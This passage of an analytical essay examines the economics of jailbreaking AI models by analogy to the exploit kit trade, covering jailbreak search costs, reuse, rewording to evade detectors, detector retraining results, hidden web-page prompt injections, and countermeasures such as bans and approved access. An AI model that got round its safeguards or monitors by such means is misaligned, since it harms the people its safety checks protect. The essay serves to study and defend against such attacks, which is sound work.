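To see how common the kits were, Grier and colleagues started from 77,353 web addresses that Google had found to be spreading malware in the spring of 2012. Together with a second feed, these led to over 10,000 different malicious programs, which the researchers ran in a sealed-off environment and sorted into families. They identified 32. Blackhole was behind 29% of the sites that delivered the malware, and its closest rival, Incognito, was behind 13%. Another 45% of the sites linked straight to a malicious file, so the researchers couldn't tell whether a kit was involved. (The paper's summary attributes 92% of the addresses to nine kits, but this seems to count the direct links as well.)

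*Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization*, by Thomas, Huang and colleagues, collects prices from earlier studies. The table combines those prices with figures from Grier and colleagues.

| Kit | Terms | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Blackhole | Rented server, one day | $50 |
| Blackhole | Rented server, one month | $500 |
| Blackhole | License, three months | $700 |
| Blackhole | License, one year | $1,500 |
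| Nuclear | One year | $1,500 |
| Neutrino | One month | $450 |
| Phoenix | License for one domain, 2009 | $400 |
| Phoenix | Later version | From $2,200 |

Grier and colleagues give the $50 as the price of an hour, and say they can't explain why an hour cost a tenth as much as a month. Thomas and colleagues give it as the price of a day, which seems more likely.

Kit authors had traditionally charged a one-time fee for software that customers ran themselves. Blackhole's author also rented out servers with the kit already installed and kept the exploits up to date, so customers didn't need to follow news about software flaws, and the author earned money for as long as they stayed. A yearly license cost about $4 a day, a twelfth of the daily rental, but it suited people who planned to use the kit for a long time and could arrange their own server.

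### What happened to the kits

By January 2013, Blackhole's author had begun buying custom exploits for a second kit that cost more and was available to fewer people, according to Krebs on Security's *Crimeware Author Funds Exploit Buying Spree* (2013). This fits the two-tier market that Herley and Florêncio expected. Restricting access also makes sense because a new exploit stays secret longer when fewer people use it.

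Russian police arrested Blackhole's author, who called himself Paunch, in October 2013. The kit stopped receiving updates and its customers went elsewhere. Trend Micro's *Exploits as a Service* (2016) names six other kits, including Angler, Neutrino and Magnitude, all three of which used the same flaw in Adobe Flash. Grier and colleagues had warned in 2012 that plenty of kits could replace any one that disappeared.

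The kits ran into more trouble when the flaws they relied on became scarcer. Flash was their most common target, and in 2016 more than a billion systems had it installed. But browsers had begun to update automatically, and later they blocked Flash by default. Adobe stopped supporting it at the end of 2020. A few kits survived for a while by attacking people who still used Internet Explorer.

The arrests probably contributed to the decline, along with software updates. Angler disappeared in 2016, at about the time Russian police arrested a gang linked to it. But nothing on the same scale replaced it, whereas other kits had taken over the market within a couple of years after Blackhole. This is most likely because a new kit would have had far fewer vulnerable visitors to attack.

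Criminals who had used kits could still send phishing emails with malicious attachments. Pay-per-install also continued in a more commercial form. *Investigating Commercial Pay-Per-Install and the Distribution of Unwanted Software* found companies paying between 10 cents and $1.50 per installation to spread unwanted software, such as programs that insert advertisements into web pages. The paper estimates that commercial pay-per-install networks drove over 60 million download attempts a week, nearly three times as many as malware did.

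### How much criminals could buy ready-made

Commoditization turns something that took skill to make into a standard good that anyone can get cheaply. Thomas and colleagues describe how far this could go. In the 1990s, a spammer might personally send the emails, store the products and ship them. Later, someone selling fake designer handbags on Twitter could buy the accounts from one supplier, the web hosting from another and the payment processing from a third, and some of those suppliers had suppliers of their own. But Thomas and colleagues leave open whether criminals buy many of these services or people mostly just advertise them.

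In *Plug and Prey*, van Wegberg, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues (2018) divided the most common kinds of profitable cybercrime into 13 parts that a criminal might want to buy. They then looked for sales of these parts on eight anonymous online markets that operated between 2011 and 2017, including Silk Road and AlphaBay. They used a program to sort about 44,000 listings into categories, and counted each piece of buyer feedback as one sale at the listed price. This probably understates the total because not every buyer leaves feedback. The table shows five of the ten categories of goods and services for other criminals.

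| Category | Listings | Estimated revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Cashing out | 12,125 | $7,864,318 |
| Websites and servers | 664 | $286,405 |
| Email lists and spam | 550 | $97,280 |
| Malware | 310 | $57,598 |
| Exploits | 115 | $17,603 |

Cashing out, or turning stolen cards and accounts into money, brought in 93% of the revenue from all ten categories. Exploits brought in 0.2%. Most were ordinary, and their median price was about $5. Guides brought in $2.6 million, about 149 times as much as exploits, mostly from advice on how to make money, trade bitcoin or run scams. The researchers found nothing on sale for three of the 13 parts, including customer support for victims.

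The $17,603 is not an estimate of what exploit kits earned. Anonymous markets suit one-time purchases, but van Wegberg and colleagues point out that they are a bad fit for subscriptions and affiliate programs, which is how kits and pay-per-install were sold. Akyazi, van Eeten and Gañán (2021) note in *Measuring Cybercrime as a Service (CaaS) Offerings in a Cybercrime Forum* that criminals also find suppliers on forums and on the suppliers' own websites.

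Van Wegberg and colleagues make a stronger argument from ransomware, malware that locks a victim's files until they pay. The FBI put ransomware profits at over $1 billion in 2016, and the main parts of a ransomware operation all seemed to be on sale. If buying these parts were enough to start a business, such profits should have drawn in many newcomers and greatly increased sales. Sales grew, but not nearly that much, so something that criminals couldn't easily buy was probably still holding them back.

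The same may be true of jailbreaks, which don't help a scammer collect the money.

### Attackers who avoid new work

Most attackers keep using an exploit for as long as it works. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, explain this by the high cost of developing a new one. Their model covers criminals who attack large numbers of computers, and leaves out spies and others who choose particular targets. If N computers have a flaw and their owners fix it at a rate λ, the number still vulnerable after time t is

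N·e^(−λt)

Allodi and colleagues cite evidence that it can take more than six months for 90% of vulnerable systems to get a patch. If it takes exactly six months, λ is about 0.38 a month. Out of a million vulnerable computers, about 316,000 are then still vulnerable after three months and 10,000 after a year.

A new exploit adds income only from the computers that the old one can no longer reach. If there are M of these and each brings in r dollars a month while it stays vulnerable, the new exploit earns roughly r·M/λ over its life (leaving out discounting, which the full model includes). The attacker should wait to develop it until these earnings would exceed the development cost.

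Suppose a new exploit costs $40,000, works on all million computers and earns 2 cents a month from each. On its own it would bring in about $52,000, a good return. But if an old exploit still works on all of them, the new one adds no income. It becomes worth developing only when the old exploit has stopped working on about 77% of the computers, which takes nearly four months.

To test the model, the researchers used records of attacks that Symantec's security products had detected on more than a million computers over periods of up to three years. They compared pairs of attacks on similar systems to see whether the second used the same flaw as the first. The second attack was more likely to use a new flaw than the old one only when the two were about 800 days apart. In *The Work-Averse Attacker Model*, Allodi and Massacci (2015) had likewise found that attackers replaced an exploit after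 about two years. They also found that new exploits followed the software's update rate, not how long people had known about a flaw.

These records contain only attacks that Symantec recognized. If its products missed many new exploits, attackers would look more reluctant to adopt new ones than they were. Still, other work that Allodi and colleagues cite found real attacks on only about 100 of 50,000 known flaws, which also suggests attackers are content with a few that work.

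### Where the comparison holds

Storm-2139, which Microsoft sued, allegedly divided its work much as the exploit kit trade did. Account resellers play a similar role to traffic sellers, because a jailbreak for a closed model is useless without an account, just as a kit was useless without visitors.

Renting suits sellers of both exploit kits and criminal chatbots because it keeps the method hidden and lets them replace it when it fails. But a month of the exploit kit Blackhole cost at least five times as much as the most expensive plan for the criminal chatbot Kriminal. One reason may be that Blackhole's customers got infected computers, which had a known resale price, while a chatbot's customers get text and must work out how to profit from it.

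Reuse is common in both trades too, since many jailbreaks keep working for months or still work after a new model is released. Attackers also disguise old methods. Caballero and colleagues found that malware distributors changed the form of their programs every 11 days on average, without changing what the programs did, so that antivirus software wouldn't recognize them. One pay-per-install service did this automatically and returned 27 different files to 27 requests. Rewording a jailbreak can also keep it from being recognized.

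### Where it breaks down

The companies fighting exploit kits could quickly shut down the addresses the kits used, but they couldn't fix the flaws in visitors' computers as quickly. Grier and colleagues found that a site hosting the attacks stayed up for a median of only 2.5 hours, while the hacked pages that sent visitors there had been around for a median of 44 days. Criminals could move the same exploits to a new address because the visitors' computers were still vulnerable. A jailbreaker whose account is banned by an AI company can also move to another one. But the company can also change the model or its filters, which can stop the jailbreak for every user at once.

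AI companies can also see more of the attacks against them, because a closed model's developer handles every request itself and can look for misuse as it happens. Google's list of dangerous sites took a median of 17 hours to flag the minority of attack sites it caught directly, and those tended to last longer than most. Allodi and colleagues warn that their model would need revising if defenders could widely detect every variant of an attack, since attackers could then no longer keep using an old exploit by disguising it. The filters on closed models may be getting closer to that level of detection, and even the public jailbreaks of 2023 were mostly easy to detect.

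How much this helps depends on how quickly the company acts. At the patching rate in the example above, an exploit yields as much in total as one that works on every computer for 2.6 months and then stops working. Attackers get much less than that from a jailbreak if the company blocks it within three weeks, but more if it lasts six months. A company that puts little effort into its safeguards therefore loses most of the advantage of running the model itself.

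Jailbreaks can also be harder to fix than browser flaws. A patch for Flash usually had little effect on harmless web pages, but broadening a filter to stop jailbreaks also blocks more legitimate requests.

Open-weight models recreate the conditions in which exploit kits did well, because the developer can't update copies that people have already downloaded. In one respect they are worse for defenders than unpatched computers, which became rarer as their owners updated or replaced them. A criminal with an uncensored model has no reason to install a safer version, so λ is zero. The copy falls behind newer models, but it can still do everything it could at release.

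Exploit kits made money because the vulnerable computers belonged to other people, so criminals needed a way in. Someone who runs their own uncensored model doesn't need a way in, so the kits' profits don't mean that selling jailbreaks for open-weight models will make anyone rich.

Businesses that build an open-weight model into their products and rarely update it may be the closest match to the old unpatched computers. An outsider would need a jailbreak to misuse those products, and a jailbreak that worked on a popular model might work on thousands of them until each business fixed its own product.

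### What the history predicts

If jailbreaks follow the same pattern, attackers will keep using one until it fails, and new ones will appear mostly after companies release models or update filters. A fix to a hosted model stops a jailbreak for everyone at once, so attackers will probably start looking for a replacement immediately, whereas exploits lost their effectiveness gradually over months. Sellers will mostly offer subscriptions and compete on how quickly they restore service. The best new jailbreaks will go to a few customers who pay more, as Blackhole's author intended for his custom exploits.

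The history also suggests that arrests and lawsuits will remove particular sellers without ending the trade, and that better safeguards on closed models will push customers towards uncensored ones. The limited evidence so far is consistent with this. Google saw more theft of AI accounts in 2026, after Microsoft sued Storm-2139. Some newer criminal chatbots seem to run on open-weight models, though Kriminal ran mostly on Grok.

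Several findings would count against these predictions. Central control would be worth much less than it seems if a cheap jailbreak for a well-defended closed model stayed on sale for a year after the model's developer learned of it, or if sellers could restore service within hours of every fix at little cost. If attackers regularly dropped jailbreaks that still worked and paid for new ones, they would be less averse to work than exploit kit users were. And if criminals kept paying for jailbroken closed models for tasks that free uncensored models did just as well, the move away from closed models would be slower than the decline of exploit kits suggests, perhaps because criminals care more about convenience than about which model they use.

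## When does a shared jailbreak remove the cost for the next user?

Someone who copies a working jailbreak doesn't have to search for one. Jailbreaks can become a standard good that takes little effort to obtain only if they work on many requests, keep working long enough for people to share them, take no skill to use, are easy to find and give answers that users can trust. These conditions conflict, because the AI company can usually find a jailbreak that strangers can easily find.

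### Spreading the search cost

FAR.AI spent an average of $278 on each universal jailbreak that its random search found in Gemini 3.1 Pro. If someone uses one five times, the search costs $55.60 per use. Over 1,000 uses, it costs about 28 cents per use, whether one person makes them all or 200 people make five each.

The number of uses depends on how long the jailbreak lasts. The table assumes 50 uses a day.

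| Company blocks it after | Total uses | Search cost per use |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 100 | $2.78 |
| 7 days | 350 | 79 cents |
| 30 days | 1,500 | 19 cents |
| 200 days | 10,000 | 2.8 cents |

These figures are for F/n, the search cost per use in the rule for when a jailbreak is worthwhile. Sharing doesn't remove c, the fees and time for each use, or r, the expected penalty. With the earlier invented values of $1 for c and $5 for r, copying a jailbreak instead of searching for one cuts the cost per use from $61.60 to $6, or 90%, for someone who makes five requests. For someone who makes 1,000 requests, it cuts the cost from $6.28 to $6, or 4%. Sharing therefore matters much more to people who want only a few answers than to a gang that would use the jailbreak all day.

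### Many requests, many models

A prompt that gets one answer is of little use to someone who wants a different one. FAR.AI's random search mostly found jailbreaks that worked in a single area, while many more of the red-teamer's jailbreaks worked in three or more. Timm and colleagues found that both approaches did best on the same combinations of model and area (a rank correlation of 0.93), so the red-teamer seems to have exploited the same weak points more effectively rather than found new ones. Once an expert has written a jailbreak that works in several areas, anyone who copies it can use it in those areas without repeating the work.

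Jailbreaks that work on several companies' models are harder to find. Gasmi and colleagues tried community prompts in 71 altered forms, and only 12 of the alterations succeeded more than 2% of the time on more than one family of models. Prompts from Discord succeeded more often on Claude models (3.9%) than on OpenAI's (1.6%), while prompts from GitHub succeeded more often on OpenAI's models (1.8%) than on Claude (0.9%). These differences are small, but they suggest that someone who switches companies may need to look for another jailbreak.

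### Surviving a new model

A jailbreak can stop working even if nobody tries to block it. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 150 small models. Developers first train a model on a huge amount of text (pretraining), then teach it how to behave, including what to refuse (post-training). The researchers used three pretraining runs for each of 25 collections of text. From each run they made two models, using the same safety training but with the examples in a different order. They then tried each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times on every model.

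Chang and colleagues found that the best of 91 jailbreak templates for a model was still the best in 67% of comparisons after a new round of post-training, but in only 27% after a new pretraining run on the same text, though the runner-up may be nearly as good. They also found that the tenth of prompts that worked best on one model worked only about 7% less often on a model from another run. Someone with a shared list of jailbreaks would probably still have many that worked, but might have to test several to find the best. These models had a billion parameters and no filters around them, so the results show how much changes by chance, before a company tries to fix anything.

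Old jailbreaks tend to work less well on newer models. *JailMeter* (2026), a paper on judging whether jailbreaks really succeed, retested 11 known methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that success generally fell with each generation. But larger models could be easier to jailbreak with complicated prompts, because they were better at following them.

Progress can also be uneven within one company. The red-teamer's candidates for FAR.AI included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, the red-teamer found about as many on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3, or more.

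A fix at one company may not reach the others. According to AI Frontiers, most AI labs exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programs entirely. Anthropic's channel for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 explicitly lets finders report the same jailbreak to other companies but doesn't pay them to do so. A jailbreak that works on several models can therefore keep working on the others for some time after the first company blocks it.

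### Ease of use

Many of the jailbreaks people shared in 2023 took almost no skill to use. The prompts on JailbreakChat typically had a blank for the user's own request. Anthropic's draft severity scale scores jailbreaks higher if they work on the first or second try or are already available online. It has no separate score for how long a jailbreak keeps working, perhaps because that depends largely on the company.

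FAR.AI's jailbreaks are harder to reproduce without its software, which turns public ideas into text a novice could paste into a chat window. If the owner of such software shares neither the software nor its results, the next person has to repeat the search.

### Prompts that mostly fail

Users also need to know whether a jailbreak has worked, which isn't always obvious. In some cases described in *JailMeter*, the model sounded willing but its answer didn't fulfill the request. In tests by Gasmi and colleagues, the models clearly refused 52.9% of the time, clearly complied 2.0% of the time, and gave ambiguous or only partly compliant responses 44.9% of the time. A novice might mistake some of these ambiguous or partial responses for successes and spend hours on useless advice.

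The table shows the success rates by where the prompts came from.

| Source | Prompts | Success rate | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discord | 85 | 2.8% | 36 |
| Reddit | 62 | 2.1% | 48 |
| Security forums | 15 | 1.7% | 59 |
| GitHub | 36 | 1.3% | 77 |

*TRACE* (2026), a paper on attacks that take several turns of conversation, gives a simple formula for what such failures cost:

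cost per success = average spending per attempt / attack success rate

At the invented $6 per attempt for fees and penalties, a free prompt that works 2.8% of the time costs about $214 per success. A jailbreak that cost $278 to find and is used 1,000 times costs about $6.28 per attempt. If it works 75% of the time, that is about $8.40 per success, so the free prompt costs about 25 times as much.

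That comparison probably understates how well the free prompts work. The success rates are averages over all 71 altered forms, and some alterations may have broken prompts that worked as posted. An average of 2.8% could also mean that one prompt in 36 nearly always works, in which case a user who found it could ignore the rest. The paper also reports success rates of 11% for prompts it rates as low risk and 17% for moderate risk, from an analysis of 22,152 tests, which are hard to reconcile with an overall rate of 2%.

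*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) also found that instructions attackers had hidden in web pages rarely worked, succeeding in 5 of 800 trials on closed models and 50 of 1,200 on small ones. Unlike someone choosing a jailbreak from a forum, these attackers can't easily see which attempts succeed, so they are less able to drop the ones that fail.

### What happens when everyone uses it

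By the formula used earlier to compare exploit prices, a jailbreak with u uses a day lasts about 1/(d + u·s) days, where s is the chance that one use leads to a fix and d the daily chance of a fix for other reasons. The total number of uses is therefore

u/(d + u·s)

This total never exceeds 1/s, however large u becomes. With the earlier invented values for a jailbreak (d = 0.1% and s = 0.05%), the limit is 2,000 uses. At 50 uses a day, the jailbreak lasts about 38 days and gets 1,923 uses, while at 5,000 a day it lasts about ten hours and gets 1,999.

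In this model, multiplying daily uses by 100 raises total uses by only 4%. The extra users mostly displace people who would have used the jailbreak later, and the search cost can't fall below $278/2,000, or about 14 cents a use. A company that takes months to respond has a much smaller s, which raises the limit on total uses.

Copying a jailbreak can also raise the expected penalty. Once a company recognizes a popular prompt, it may be able to search its records for other accounts that used it, while a private jailbreak gives it less to search for. If this raised a copier's expected penalty from $5 to $6 a use, the extra dollar would outweigh the 28 cents that a heavy user saves by not having to find a jailbreak.

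### How quickly a detector catches up

A company can respond faster by updating a separate detector than by retraining the model. *JailbreaksOverTime* notes that retraining a leading model is slow and expensive, so the model's own refusals may be months behind the latest jailbreaks. Detectors also need updates. When the researchers set theirs to flag 0.1% of harmless prompts by mistake and never updated it, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months.

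The weekly retraining could use the detector's own outputs as labels. Retrained this way, the detector missed only 0.3% of jailbreaks, the same as a version retrained with correct labels from people. Using its own labels worked because new jailbreaks resembled earlier ones closely enough for the detector to label them correctly. In the last month of data, retraining monthly worked as well as retraining weekly.

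Self-training can make a detector worse if it starts with too little labeled data. With only one week of labeled examples, the self-trained detector caught 97.5% of jailbreaks, compared with 98.0% for a detector that was never updated (both at a 1% false alarm rate). The self-trained detector was probably learning from its own incorrect labels.

The dataset may make detection look easier than it is. Of roughly 3,900 jailbreak attempts, 3,000 came from the 76 JailbreakChat prompts, which the researchers combined with different harmful requests, so each prompt appeared about 39 times on average. Nobody in the data was trying to evade this detector. The results are most relevant to popular public prompts. If the detector were updated weekly, a jailbreak used 50 times a day would still get about 350 uses before an update.

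Detectors do worse when attackers switch to an unfamiliar kind of jailbreak. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) tested a monitor that checks a stream of prompts and raises an alarm after three suspicious readings in a row. In its standard setting, the monitor detected 47% of switches to a new kind of jailbreak, with an average delay of about nine steps. A more sensitive setting detected 57%, but it also raised alarms 5.9% of the time, rather than 3.5%, when attackers switched between known kinds.

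### Who pays after a patch

People can still use the idea behind a jailbreak after companies block the original prompt. Timm and colleagues expected exact copies of well-known prompts to work poorly because companies block them, so they mostly took ideas from public sources and wrote their own versions. The $278 is therefore largely the cost of adapting ideas, since FAR.AI didn't have to invent most of them. Similarly, when OpenAI's safeguards stopped many shared prompts in late 2023, reworded versions did better than the originals.

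Someone still has to reword the jailbreak, and most users would prefer that somebody else did it. Suppose it takes three hours and the person doing it values an hour at $20, for a cost of $60. If 1,000 people would each gain $1 from having the jailbreak work again, the rewording is worth $1,000 to them together, but none of them would spend $60 to gain $1. Economists call this a public goods problem. The users could split the cost at six cents each, but strangers on a forum can't easily arrange that.

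The work therefore falls to people who have another reason to do it. A hobbyist may enjoy the three hours, and someone with an audience gets credit for being first. The few accounts that kept refining prompts for months in 2023 may have done much of this work for everyone else. A seller with 200 subscribers can recover the $60 by charging each of them 30 cents, so customers are partly paying for someone to repair the jailbreak after each patch. A heavy user, such as a fraud gang, might do the work for its own use and keep the result private.

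Researchers also put work into adapting jailbreaks, but usually don't share the adaptations publicly. FAR.AI removed operational details from its report and offers the full version only to governments, AI safety institutes, leading developers and established security researchers. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) recommends that testers withhold exact prompts, reusable templates and automation code, because these make attacks easier to reproduce or adapt. Developers would learn the general cause of a failure, and approved auditors could inspect the rest. Withholding these details leaves more work for the next user, but also makes it harder for outsiders to check the results.

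### When software does the searching

AI tools that automate the search lower F for anyone whose time is expensive or who lacks the skill, and they make repeated searches practical. Attackers who want lasting access need a new jailbreak after every patch, so their search cost per use is

F/(u·T)

where T is the number of days until the next patch. At $278, with 50 uses a day and a patch every week, this is 79 cents. If automation cuts F by half, it falls to 40 cents. If the company also uses automation and patches twice as fast, it goes back to 79 cents.

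Companies have some advantages over attackers. They can search for jailbreaks before release without risking bans, and use what they find to train their safeguards. Timm and colleagues say their method could produce millions of test prompts for this purpose, and argue that weaknesses that are easy to find this way are also easy to patch. If a company fixes 90% of the jailbreaks that an attacker's search could find, the attacker has to try about ten times as many candidates, which raises the cost from $278 to roughly $2,780. The company would have to fix 99% to raise the cost a hundredfold.

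Attackers need only one jailbreak that the company missed, and automated searches can produce jailbreaks that look nothing like the ones people write. The self-trained detector in *JailbreaksOverTime* caught 14% of the successful attacks from one automated method and 10% from another. A second monitor, which tested whether a suspicious prompt also unlocked answers to other harmful questions, caught 79% and 51%. It did worse than the first on ordinary jailbreaks, so a company would want both.

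Adaptive searches remain expensive, but someone who pays for one can share the resulting prompt for free. Davies emphasizes that attackers and defenders adapt to each other. Automation probably helps companies more than attackers if companies use it continually and can update their filters within days. Otherwise, cheaper searches mostly help attackers.

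## Which measures change the incentives, and who has reason to pay for them?

A jailbreak is worthwhile when V·q − (F/n + c + r) > U. The left side is the expected value of the answer (V·q) minus the cost of finding the jailbreak, spread over its uses (F/n), the cost of each use (c) and the expected penalty (r). The right side is the value of the best alternative (U). Each countermeasure changes at least one of these terms, and the people who pay for it are often not the people it protects.

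| Measure | What it changes | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger safeguards | Raises F | The developer, and lawful users who get refusals |
| Faster fixes | Lowers n | The developer |
| Identity checks and bans | Raises c and r | All users, in time and privacy |
| Prosecution and takedowns | Raises r | Taxpayers |
| Approved access | Raises U for professionals | The developer, which has to vet applicants |

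### Stronger safeguards and faster fixes

In the month before it released Claude Fable 5, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on its cyber safeguards by moving staff from other teams. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that testers spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards and found no universal jailbreak. But *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that the UK's AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days.

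Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001) explains why spending more on defense can bring disappointing results. Suppose a program has a million flaws, each very hard to find. An attacker who tests it for 1,000 hours finds one. A defender who tests it for 10 million hours finds about 10,000, but there is still only about a 1% chance that the attacker's flaw is among them. Defenders may do better against jailbreaks, because many jailbreaks resemble each other. According to AI Frontiers, some methods let a company block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

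Besides getting more refusals, lawful users give up some privacy. Anthropic requires customer data for Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks, and says this has hurt it with customers.

Fixing jailbreaks faster works best when they are expensive to find. People used the $278 jailbreak 50 times a day, so blocking it after 7 days instead of 30 raised the search cost per use by only 60 cents, which would deter almost nobody. If it had cost $14,200 to find, the same change would have raised the search cost per use from about $9.50 to $40.60.

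A company can't fix a jailbreak it hasn't heard about. In October 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper, who co-wrote the AI Frontiers article, emailed a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon. He got only an automated reply. Google directs people to the feedback buttons in its products, which don't let them describe a method. Anthropic says it is setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. Paying someone to read the reports must be one of the cheapest measures available.

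### Identity checks, arrests and takedowns

Identity checks make a banned account harder to replace. In the earlier example, an attacker spent about $170 replacing banned accounts at $10 each. If each account needed a stolen identity and cost $50, the attacker would spend about $850. Stolen accounts weaken this measure because their owners have already passed the check. The checks also exclude people who lack the right documents or have good reasons to stay anonymous.

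Police have used arrests and takedowns against booters, websites that rent out attacks that flood a victim's internet connection. Like criminal chatbots, booters charge a small subscription and require little skill from their customers. Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019) compared police actions with five years of attack records in *Booting the Booters*. Well-publicized court cases had no consistent effect, and taking down a single booter reduced attacks only briefly. Broader actions had longer-lasting effects. After Hack Forums closed its booter section, attacks were lower for 13 weeks. In December 2018 the FBI combined takedowns with arrests, and attacks were down by about a third for at least ten weeks.

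A larger operation began in December 2022. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu et al., 2025) found that over half of the sites in the first wave came back, typically within a day, as did every site in the second wave, typically within two days. But the returning sites lost 80% to 90% of their visitors. The first wave cut attacks worldwide by 20% to 40%, while the second had little effect.

Taking down criminal chatbots would probably also disrupt them for weeks or months. It may damage a seller's reputation more than the service, which matters because buyers already worry about being cheated. It would not affect people who find their own jailbreaks or run an uncensored model at home.

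### Approved access for professionals

Companies can also make the lawful alternative better. In the first worked example, the jailbreak could never net more than $44 per use, so a professional who gets $45 from approved access has no reason to look for one. Criminals shouldn't be able to get approval, so their U should stay the same. The company can then keep strict filters for everyone else without driving away the professionals.

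Anthropic's main program of this kind is Project Glasswing, which gives selected organizations access to Claude Mythos to find and fix flaws in their own software. In *The week that changed AI*, Herrera and Nolan (2026) report that it started with 12 launch partners, added about 40 more American companies, and then expanded to a list of 111 organizations approved by the US government. In November 2026 Anthropic said that organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for access to the newest version, Mythos 5.2. OpenAI similarly reserves its more permissive cyber tools for people and organizations it has verified.

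Nobody seems to have measured whether these programs reduce jailbreaking, but they do leave people out. *On Fable and Export Controls*, a statement from AI Village, a group that organizes public tests of AI models, points out that many independent and open-source developers depend on AI to fix flaws quickly and that many are not American. A volunteer who maintains widely used software may have a harder time getting approved than a bank.

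Vetting can also go wrong. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 organizations to the list of 111. The government suspected one of them, a South Korean telecommunications company, of having ties to China, and Anthropic cut off a telecommunications company at the government's request. Approved accounts are more valuable to thieves than ordinary ones because they have fewer safeguards.

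### What the developer gains from safety

Anderson argued that poor security often comes from poor incentives, because the people who could prevent the harm don't suffer it. In his example, when an American customer disputed a cash machine withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong or refund the money. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was nearly impossible. Banks there became careless and suffered a wave of fraud. American banks had less fraud even though they spent less on security.

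AI developers are in a similar position to the careless banks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safeguard costs a company $10 million a year in staff, computing and lost customers. It prevents $40 million of harm a year, of which $2 million would have fallen on the company. Society gains a net $30 million, but the company loses $8 million. The company would break even only if it had to bear a quarter of the harm.

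Yet some companies spend a lot on safeguards. Their customers may not want to be associated with a model that helped a terrorist, their staff may care about misuse, and the companies may hope to avoid regulation. These motives are stronger at some companies than at others, which helps explain why FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for two flagship models and none for two others.

### When another model will do

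An attacker refused by one model can try another, which criminologists call displacement. Suppose a criminal can net $60 per task with the best model, $50 with a rival's and $30 with an open-weight one. If the best model becomes impossible to jailbreak, the criminal switches to the rival's and loses $10 per task. If the rival's does too, the criminal switches to the open-weight model and the loss grows to $30. Together, the two companies therefore reduce the criminal's earnings by three times as much as the leading company would alone, but they cannot push those earnings below $30.

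Displacement is often incomplete for other crimes. Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures such as better locks and street lighting. They found displacement in about a quarter of their observations, and a drop in nearby crime about as often. But a burglar has to travel to another neighborhood, while a software platform can automatically send a refused request to a competitor's model, as one platform for life scientists did in 2026.

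A safeguard achieves the most when no other model can do what it blocks. Anthropic's rules for Fable 5 partly follow this logic, since they are meant to block searches for software flaws that other widely available models can't easily find. Such a safeguard loses value as competitors catch up. In the example, its value falls from $10 to nothing once the rival's model is as good.

### Did a jailbreak cause the June withdrawal?

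On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to get a license before giving any foreign national access to the models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, and led Anthropic to suspend both models for everyone.

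In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave a reason other than a jailbreak. He wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia could use the models, according to Reuters, which saw a copy (Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). When he withdrew the controls on June 30, he again referred to "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

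Both sides nevertheless described a jailbreak as the trigger. Anthropic said that day that it understood that the government was responding to one. Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak. According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused.

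Herrera and Nolan reconstruct the events from interviews with more than half a dozen people involved. Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak and told Anthropic. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to raise it with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. The next day the administration demanded a fix or a withdrawal, and Lutnick's letter arrived just after 5 p.m. Amazon may not have been the only source of concern, because at least five other companies called officials, according to an Axios report quoted in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #2*.

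Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, gave Congress a different account in July. He said "it wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). He would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns.

These accounts can all be true. A jailbreak very probably set off the order, and the legal argument for it rested on fear of foreign intelligence services. But the same jailbreak might not have led to an order against another company. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models, and the National Security Agency had been pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite.

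Experts also disagreed about whether the finding was dangerous. *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (Axios, 2026) cites people familiar with Amazon's concerns, who said the jailbreak got Fable 5 to write "proofs of concept", programs that demonstrate a flaw. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist to whom Anthropic privately showed Amazon's paper, argues in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the paper described ordinary defensive work. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to produce one demonstration of an exploit, and every other model Anthropic later tested could produce it too, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

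The controls didn't apply to those other models. On June 26 the government let selected American organizations use Mythos 5 again, and four days later it lifted the controls on both models. In a letter quoted in techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments, which include telling the government about malicious activity.

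### What the withdrawal did to the incentive to publish

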